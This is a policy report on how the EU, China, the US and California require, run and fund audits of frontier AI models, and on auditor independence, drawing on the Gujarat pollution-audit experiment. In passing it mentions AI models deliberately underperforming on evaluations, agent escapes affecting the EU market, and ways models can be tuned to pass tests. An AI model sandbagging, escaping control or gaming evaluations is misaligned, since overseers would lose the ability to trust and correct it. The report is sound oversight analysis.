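OpenAI has supported rules of this kind, but only in general terms. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena in September that the large developers as well as safety advocates already backed disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. OpenAI signed the White House accord, which provides for outside auditors, and said in its reply to California's suit that it wanted "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". These positions are compatible with an audit that checks OpenAI against its own framework, but they don't commit the company to the bill's most demanding provision, under which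 a licensed outsider would judge whether that framework is good enough.

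## Laws under which a public body sets or runs the tests

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to test a frontier model itself, with or without the developer's agreement. This power goes well beyond anything in the three American state laws. China sets numerical requirements for some of its tests. A US bill introduced in November would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release.

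### The duty to test in Article 55

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, which is one tenth of California's threshold. Developers who release such a model under an open licence still have these duties (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

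The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires these developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). The article does not specify how many hours of testing or trials are needed, or set a pass mark.

Still, Article 55 holds developers to the state of the art, a standard they didn't write. Osier could pass an Illinois audit after spending one day on its 40 exercises, because its framework promised only "appropriate" testing. Under Article 55, the Commission could find that one day falls short of the state of the art. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €20 billion, Osier could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

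But the developer decides first what the state of the art requires. The Act has no licensing step, so a model can be on sale for months before the Commission disagrees, and the developer can then take the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the Act's details, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list, so they must show compliance another way.

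Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. The developer has to look for others itself. Appendix 3 then sets conditions for the evaluations:

- The results must be valid and reproducible.
- Elicitation must be state of the art. It has to match what the relevant attackers could manage, and minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.
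- Evaluators must have adequate access, including, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- They must have enough time. For most risks and methods, the Code considers "at least 20 business days" appropriate.
- They must also have enough computing power, staff and engineering support.

Under these conditions, Osier's first run, in which the model solved 14 of the 40 exercises, would not have counted because it used too little elicitation. The outside evaluator accepted ten days and a model that refused hacking requests, but the Code would have entitled it to ask for more time and fuller access to the model.

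The 20 days are an example of an appropriate period, not a fixed minimum, so a developer can argue for fewer. OpenAI has signed the Code, yet it gave SecureBio four days with Astra. The company might reply that its own staff or other evaluators had longer, but Appendix 3 also entitles outside evaluators to adequate time.

The Code defines the state of the art as going "beyond best practice", so if one developer publishes a better way to elicit hacking ability, its rivals should match it. This raises the standard, whereas clauses in some companies' frameworks allow a careless rival to lower it. Rivals can't be expected to match methods that nobody has published.

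The developer sets its own pass mark. Each signatory must define measurable risk tiers, add a safety margin, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. It may go ahead only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. Osier could keep "half of the hacking exercises" as its pass mark if it could justify the figure in writing. The AI Office receives the explanation in a report before the model goes on the market. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Officials can therefore check how the company graded its model, but usually only after the company has decided whether the risk is acceptable.

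#### When an outsider has to test

Signatories must also have qualified independent outsiders evaluate each model, with two exemptions.

The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur, it must score no higher than the earlier model on quick benchmarks, and there must be no other grounds for thinking it riskier. A cheaper, weaker version of Osier 5 would probably qualify, and sending it back to outside evaluators would waste scarce time.

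But the developer may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. Suppose Osier releases six updates in a row, and each solves one more hacking exercise than the last. If each update can serve as the reference for the next, Osier's model could go from solving 14 exercises to 20, the threshold in the company's own framework, without an outsider testing any of the updates. The Code does not clearly rule this out, although the AI Office could object that the risk had materially increased over the six updates.

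The second exemption applies if a developer looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Searches could fail often, because there are only a few hundred specialists in the world. A developer could also make its search fail by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

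It therefore matters who counts as a qualified evaluator. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on qualifications and independence, and discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. If it publishes the scores, developers will find it harder to claim that no suitable evaluator exists, or to choose a weak one and call it adequate.

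In March 2025, Elias Papadopoulos of the internet lobby group DOT Europe disputed the whole requirement, telling Euronews (2025) that mandatory third-party assessment was "not an obligation in the AI Act itself". He has a point, since the Act's recitals mention internal or independent external testing as alternatives. But the Commission now describes external evaluators as a key element of assessing systemic risk, citing Article 55. A developer outside the Code could still try to comply with in-house tests alone, and the Commission would have to decide whether they were enough.

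### The Commission's own tests

Under Article 92, the Commission can run the tests itself on two grounds, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. It can check whether a developer complies with the Act when the developer's documents are insufficient, and it can investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The AI Office must consult the AI Board first, and it may discuss the developer's internal testing with the developer before asking for access.

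The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It works as follows:

1. The Commission issues a decision stating what access it wants, on what conditions and by when. It can also specify a minimum speed. A team that needs 30,000 trials would take 30 days through an interface that allows 1,000 a day, and three days through one that allows 10,000.
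2. The developer provides the access. This may cover source code, model weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees", or further.
3. The developer must remove technical or other constraints that would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Refusal training could be one. The Osier evaluator who mostly measured refusals would have had good grounds to demand another version.
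4. If the test's integrity or confidentiality requires it, the Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do.
5. The Commission can appoint outside experts. It considers their shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers in the previous 12 months. Experts declare their interests, and the developer can submit reasoned objections, but the Commission decides.
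6. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

At this layer, the Commission decides what is enough, since the regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation and no pass mark. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked for the length to depend on the model's complexity and risk, for explicit access to models both with and without their safeguards, and for published summaries of the findings. The final text requires none of these, though the ban on constraints may provide much of the access he asked for. Without published summaries, the public might not learn how demanding the Commission's tests were.

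The rule on experts could be hard to apply, because most experienced evaluators have agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. The regulation lets the Commission appoint these evaluators anyway. Uuk proposed accepting people with past ties until August 2028 and then excluding anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months, which would give a profession of independent evaluators time to develop.

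#### Industry's objections

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the proposal for employee-level access a "dangerous precedent". It wanted officials to use ordinary interfaces where possible and seek access to the model only as a last resort. It also argued that the Act doesn't authorise any interim measures against general-purpose models, a question that only a court can settle.

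BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected strongly to sharing model weights. Regulators tell developers to guard the weights closely, and an evaluator who had them could retrain the model for other purposes. BSA also warned that changing a system's state might alter a live model, and that a company without logs could not check whether testers kept to their stated purpose.

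The concern about theft is reasonable. METR has already lost an access key to attackers, and an agency holding copies of several companies' weights would be a very attractive target. But most evaluators don't need a copy, because they can work with the weights on the developer's own machines, which the regulation allows. The Commission should insist on a copy only when that isn't enough.

A compromise on logging is also workable. Uuk supports switching logs off because a developer that can watch the tests could adapt its model to them. A log that recorded only who connected and how much data left the building would help protect the weights without revealing the test questions. BSA suggested that the two sides agree on a logging protocol, which could specify a log like this.

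AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, raised a different objection. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, it complained that the standard of employee-level access varies from one developer to the next. A company that lets only five people handle its weights would seem to have to give testers less access than one that lets 500. The final regulation deals with this by allowing the Commission to ask for more access than employees get.

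The Commission made some concessions to developers, who now have at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft, and can comment on the choice of experts. It kept the draft's provisions on weights, employee-level access and interim measures.

Anthropic has since voluntarily given METR roughly the same access as an employee, so it is harder to argue that such access is unworkable. Companies can still reasonably be more comfortable with an evaluator they chose than with one the EU appoints.

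#### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has so far requested information, sending its first formal requests in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered the safety and security of models, their monitoring after release, and independent external evaluations. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

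The Commission took a harder tone after the summer's incidents with AI agents. On 11 September, a spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also said the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had announced no evaluation under Article 92, so nobody yet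 knows how hard it would test a model.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as he says happened at Hugging Face.

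If a court rejected this view, the Commission's powers over testing before release could be weaker. Officials could demand the same access that an employee has to a model already on sale, but perhaps not to a more capable successor still in development. Signatories of the Code have also promised to assess risks during development, but they signed it voluntarily.

The AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, the kind that METR is doing at Anthropic. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts what access, duration and publication rights would be appropriate. If the office decides that employee-level access is the state of the art, Article 55 could require every developer of a model with systemic risk to provide the access that Anthropic voluntarily gave METR.

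### China's numbers

China comes closest to writing testing intensity into a rule as a set of numbers. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that sets out what the assessment must include. A national standard built on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The main figures in the 2024 document are:

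| What the company tests | Size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's answers | At least 2,000 questions, covering 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | At least 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | At least 500 | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

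These numbers guarantee a minimum of effort, and compliance is easier to check than with most Western rules. A company can't claim that 50 questions were "appropriate", and an official can reject an application without arguing about the state of the art. The rule also penalises a service for refusing too much.

But the company writes the question bank itself, so it could meet the required number with 2,000 easy questions, and it could train its model on them. Chinese officials have tested models with their own questions before approving them. This limits such cheating, but it relies on the officials' judgement rather than the published numbers.

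A company could also take advantage of chance. Suppose 89% of a service's answers to a bank of 2,000 questions are acceptable. A random sample of 1,000 answers has about a 9% chance of reaching 90%. If the company draws five samples and reports only the best, that chance rises to about 37%. To prevent this, a rule would have to require the company to report every sample or let someone else draw it.

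A service can also score well on average while failing one subject completely. The most sensitive risks need at least 50 questions each. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on each of four such risks, a service could answer all 200 unacceptably and still score 90%.

Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy. A 90% pass mark may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but it is far too low for instructions that could kill thousands of people. The document directs companies to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself, or helps with malware or biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no numerical requirement for any of these. It also doesn't require anyone to test a model with its safeguards removed, so a service could pass easily even if the underlying model had a dangerous ability.

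### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would require the NSA to review models before their release, whereas the EU mostly acts afterwards. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA.

Before first releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The developer would have to do so again after substantial modifications, which might include letting Osier 5 browse the web. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

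Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, so the NSA would in effect set the pass mark for each model separately. It could therefore respond to abilities that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law. However, developers would find it hard to know the pass mark in advance, and the public might never learn it, because much of the reasoning could be classified.

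If the government hadn't finished its review after 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer could release the model anyway. The opposite rule would let an agency block a model indefinitely by doing nothing, a serious danger when politicians quarrel with particular companies. But the deadline makes the safety standard depend partly on the NSA's staffing. If five developers each release a major model every 110 days, the NSA would have one or two 30-day reviews under way on average. If each model also had three substantial modifications, it would have five or six. A developer that wanted less scrutiny could submit models at a busy time or hand over its documents late. The Commerce Department could prevent late documents from shortening the review by starting the clock only when the file is complete.

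The review would also leave a gap, because it covers what a model could help people do. The NSA would examine the separate danger of an agent exceeding its instructions only as far as it bears on hacking or weapons. Gottheimer has named accountability for rogue agents as a subject for the next Congress. His bill will lapse in early January unless it passes before then.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's AISI has some of the most experienced public testers in the world, but no law lets them require a test. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers but has not yet shown that it can use them to test a frontier model well.

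### Who sets what

| Regime | Scope | Access | Time | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | The developer, for systemic risks as the Act defines them | The developer | The developer | The developer, though the Commission can find its testing inadequate |
| EU, Code of Practice | The Code for four risks, the developer for the rest | The developer, which must give evaluators adequate access | The developer, with 20 business days as a guide | The developer, which must justify it |
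| EU, Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission, up to employee level or beyond | The Commission | The Commission, case by case |
| China's standard | The standard lists the risks, and the company writes the questions | The company, which tests its own service | No set time | The standard |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The bill, for cyber threats and weapons | The bill and the regulations under it | The bill: 30 days, possibly 60 | The NSA, unless it misses its deadline |
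| United Kingdom | AISI and the developer, by agreement | The developer, by consent | The developer, by consent | The developer |

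## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A public body can write a strict standard and still get lenient audits if each company picks and pays its own auditor. An auditor that wants Osier's contract next year has a reason to be lenient, and Osier has a reason to hire the auditor it expects to be most lenient. Under the Illinois law, large developers will hire their own auditors from 2028, subject to conditions on independence, so AI regulators will soon face this problem.

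### How an audit becomes lenient

Suppose Osier's framework promises "adequate" elicitation before each release. The auditor would commit fraud if it claimed to have read the testing logs without opening them. If it read the logs, saw that Osier's engineers gave the model two attempts at each exercise instead of ten, and decided that two were adequate, it would be judging loosely but might sincerely believe its conclusion.

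Osier can also get a lenient audit even if every auditor is honest and careful. Suppose there are five auditors, and each independently has a 30% chance of finding Osier's elicitation adequate. If a public body picks one at random, Osier has a 30% chance of passing. If Osier can learn all five auditors' views before hiring one, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Real auditors share training and methods, so they would agree more often and Osier would gain less by shopping around.

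Each problem needs its own remedy. Repeating part of an auditor's work exposes invented results. A more precise standard, such as "ten attempts at each exercise", leaves less room for loose judgement. If Osier doesn't choose its auditor, it can't shop for one, but the auditor could still be careless or dishonest.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

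Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit in three seasons to measure pollutants in its air and water. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

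The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings. These "back-checks" typically took place about ten days after the auditor's visit, and nobody announced them in advance.
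4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of airborne particle readings at these plants were above the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

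| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. They also changed the behavior of auditors who had been misreporting. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein proposed in 1997 that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are evidence against that theory, because auditors there became much more truthful when they had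 a financial reason to be.

Plants with the new audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends heavily on a few extreme readings, and capping the highest 1% roughly halves it.

The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because an honest report gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, under 10% were this severe.

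Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a bundle, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but this compares two periods rather than randomly chosen groups. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could simply keep a higher fee if nobody checked its work, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

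They tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, and warn that these numbers depend on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

### Credit ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They once sold their ratings to investors, but most now charge the companies that issue the debt. Standard & Poor's made this change in 1974, when its rival Moody's was already charging issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it. Once issuers paid, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds where the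 agency could expect high fees or where the borrower was weak.

Duflo and colleagues cite later work by Strobl and Xia that points the same way. It compares two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

The best-known failure came in the 2008 financial crisis. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The collapse in house prices would have caused many downgrades whoever had paid for the ratings, so this figure doesn't show how much of the error came from the fees. The comparison of bonds from the 1970s is better evidence of the fees' effect.

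Supply-chain audits give a similar result. Big brands send private auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, unpaid overtime and dangerous conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, or when the team had less training or experience.

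These studies did not assign payers at random. A brand that pays for its own audits may deal with different factories from one that makes suppliers pay, and the statistical controls may miss some of the differences. Still, the findings agree with those of the Gujarat experiment, where assignment was random.

The results for training and repeat visits make it harder to decide whether AI developers should change auditors. A new team brings a fresh perspective but needs time to understand the developer's systems, and few people have the skills to replace the old team.

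Having an AI developer's customers pay for the audit, as investors once paid for credit ratings, also wouldn't be enough. An investor loses money if a bond rated safe defaults, but an AI model's customers may lose nothing when it harms strangers, so they might be content with a lenient audit too.

### A market of licensed auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different use of competition in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the safety outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which. Hadfield and Clark expected competition among the regulators to produce better methods of regulation than a government could develop itself.

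Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has a similar plan for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that developers would opt in and get partial protection from liability in return. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that IVOs would insulate technical facts from the political decisions that depend on them.

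Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, objected in July 2026 that such a market would reward speed and low cost. An IVO that asked for another month of testing would lose clients to one that applied the government's minimum rules and finished in a week. He compares IVOs to the rating agencies, which were also certified by the government. If an agency's analyst thought a package of loans didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. An agency that refused lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened its survival.

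The proposals address this through licensing. An IVO that fails to achieve the outcomes the government sets can lose its licence, and all its clients with it. Whether this outweighs the incentive to keep one contract depends on the odds of getting caught. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an honest report would certainly cost an IVO a $3 million contract and that its licence is worth $20 million. Leniency then pays unless it carries more than a 15% chance of losing the licence.

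If the government looks into an IVO's work only after a disaster, the chance of catching a lenient audit is probably far below 15%. If it repeats a random fifth of the IVO's audits and always recognises a lenient one, the chance is 20% and the IVO does better by being honest. If it recognises only half of the lenient ones, the chance falls to 10% and the IVO again does better by being lenient.

The Gujarat evidence supports Scholl here. Auditors under the old rules could lose their certificates, yet they falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The threat of losing a licence is much more effective when somebody routinely checks the auditor's work.

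The threat of closure is also weaker when auditors are scarce. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because they worry about having too few left. The accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. A government with three licensed AI auditors would be very reluctant to close one of them.

Random assignment would stop developers from switching to a more accommodating IVO. Scholl replies that it would also destroy the competition that was supposed to improve the science of testing. It would end competition for developers' business, but auditors could still compete for pay or work awarded for accuracy. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the accurate ones 50% more than the least accurate. A government could assign IVOs to developers at random and give more work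 to the IVOs whose findings prove most accurate.

### What California enacted

Fathom sponsored SB 813, a California bill based on its plan, but the legislature removed much of the plan before passing the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes the changes. In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over harm done by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise.

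By the summer, the bill instead created a commission to write two standards, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains. One was a minimum for complying with state law, and the other was an advanced standard based on emerging best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have enough expertise in health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. BSA welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed the commission and the state-written standards.

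Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors more generally. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

#### Registration and credentials

Mondaq reports that under AB 1405, nobody in California may offer or conduct a covered audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must keep its reports for at least ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limitations and how to fix the deficiencies it found. The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

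SB 813 adds an optional credential. To become an IVO, an auditor must show expertise in assessing AI risks and tell the agency which benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state therefore judges an auditor's competence but doesn't set a level of safety for models to reach. In both Hadfield and Clark's proposal and Fathom's, the first element is that the government sets the outcomes. Without it, an IVO may have only the developer's own framework to check against.

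#### Independence

Under AB 1405, an auditor can't accept an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also can't evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. As Mondaq describes it, this last rule covers people who move from a developer to an auditor. A tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason to please it, and Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

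SB 813 lets an IVO charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. Osier therefore can't promise a bonus for a pass, but it can still hire a different IVO the next year if Osier fails. In any long relationship, the risk of losing the client is the larger incentive. The law also doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of an IVO's work, though the agency could add this when it writes the detailed criteria.

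#### Liability

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a developer in court if the developer ignored a flaw the auditor reported and that flaw later caused the harm.

The earlier presumption of reasonable care would have given developers a much stronger reason to get audited, but it would also have made a lenient certificate far more valuable. Since the state doesn't assign the auditors or recheck their work, the weaker clause is probably safer.

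#### The executive order

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the requirements for IVOs. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register of auditors.

The order also told the agency to consult national experts and send recommendations to the governor's office by 16 November 2026, on four subjects:

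- placing IVO staff on site at frontier developers
- having IVOs verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, verified by the government
- requiring developers to report incidents in which they lose control of a model.

Mondaq's account mentions no duty to publish these recommendations. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the experts were also to consider whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate audit. Such standards would restore part of what the legislature removed in August. If California places IVO staff inside companies, who picks the IVO will matter even more, because a team that spends a year in a developer's offices depends on the developer's cooperation every day.

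### Ways of paying

An auditor has most to fear from whoever can end its income. The main funding models differ in who that is:

| Source of money | Who can end the auditor's income | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | The developer, by hiring another auditor | Rewards lenient auditors |
| Industry levy | Whoever hands out the money | Changes little if each developer still picks its auditor |
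| Pooled fund that assigns auditors | The fund | Developers may control the fund or stop contributing |
| Public budget | Legislators and ministers | Political pressure and budget cuts |
| Donations | Donors | May be too small, or stop without warning |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, combine a levy on developers with assignment of assessors by a fund. Leading developers would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period.

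Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would raise $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even $10 million would cover at least 16 of the most basic audits a year. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days needs only three or four a year, so money would not be the obstacle.

But the plan relies on voluntary contributions, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would set up the fund. If an assessor embarrassed several large contributors, they could stop contributing. A compulsory levy would be harder to escape, and publishing the rules for assigning auditors would make it harder for the fund to favour one company.

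People who disagree about much else support the idea. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's policy proposals also call for government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer.

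Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay auditors. This has an advantage over payment by the developer, because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. But auditors paid by insurers would concentrate on harms for which the developer is liable. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single arrangement, because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

Public funding makes an auditor independent of the industry, but not of politics. A minister who wanted good relations with a developer could cut the budget of an institute that kept finding problems, and a minister with a grudge against the developer could press the institute to find more. Donations make an auditor independent of both industry and politics for as long as the donors stay interested. METR has raised enough to work without fees, but it may be hard for every group that regulators need to do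 the same. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field.

### Losing access instead of income

Evaluators also depend on developers for access to their models, and none of these arrangements deals with that. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise their access to future models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they "have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". An evaluator funded entirely by donations could feel this pressure as strongly as one that charges fees.

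In Gujarat, a plant under the new rules had to use the auditor it was assigned, but an AI developer can still turn most evaluators away. A fund could assign Osier an auditor, but without a legal right of entry the auditor could do only what Osier allowed. Over 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. This would help because if a company excluded a group that criticized it, other groups would still have access, and outsiders could ask why that one had been excluded.

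### How far the Gujarat result carries over

In Gujarat, between 34 and 42 audit firms served a few hundred plants. In frontier AI, a handful of developers share a small number of evaluators, most of whom specialise. If a fund wanted to assign OpenAI an auditor for the risk of losing control of a model, and excluded anyone who already had an agreement with the company, it would have to rule out METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. It might then have only one or two candidates left, too few for random assignment to make much difference.

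The fund could still choose the auditor itself, and that alone would stop a developer from shopping around. It would probably have to appoint auditors for several years at a time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor must invest a lot in understanding a client, as in finance. Longer terms make the auditor more likely to grow too close to the company, so someone independent of both has to check the auditor's work.

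A fixed fee would be easy to copy, but frontier AI doesn't clearly need one yet. In 2026, the specialist evaluators aren't undercutting one another with audits priced too low to be genuine. But if laws like Illinois's create demand for hundreds of compliance audits in other parts of the industry, commercial firms could start to compete on price, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

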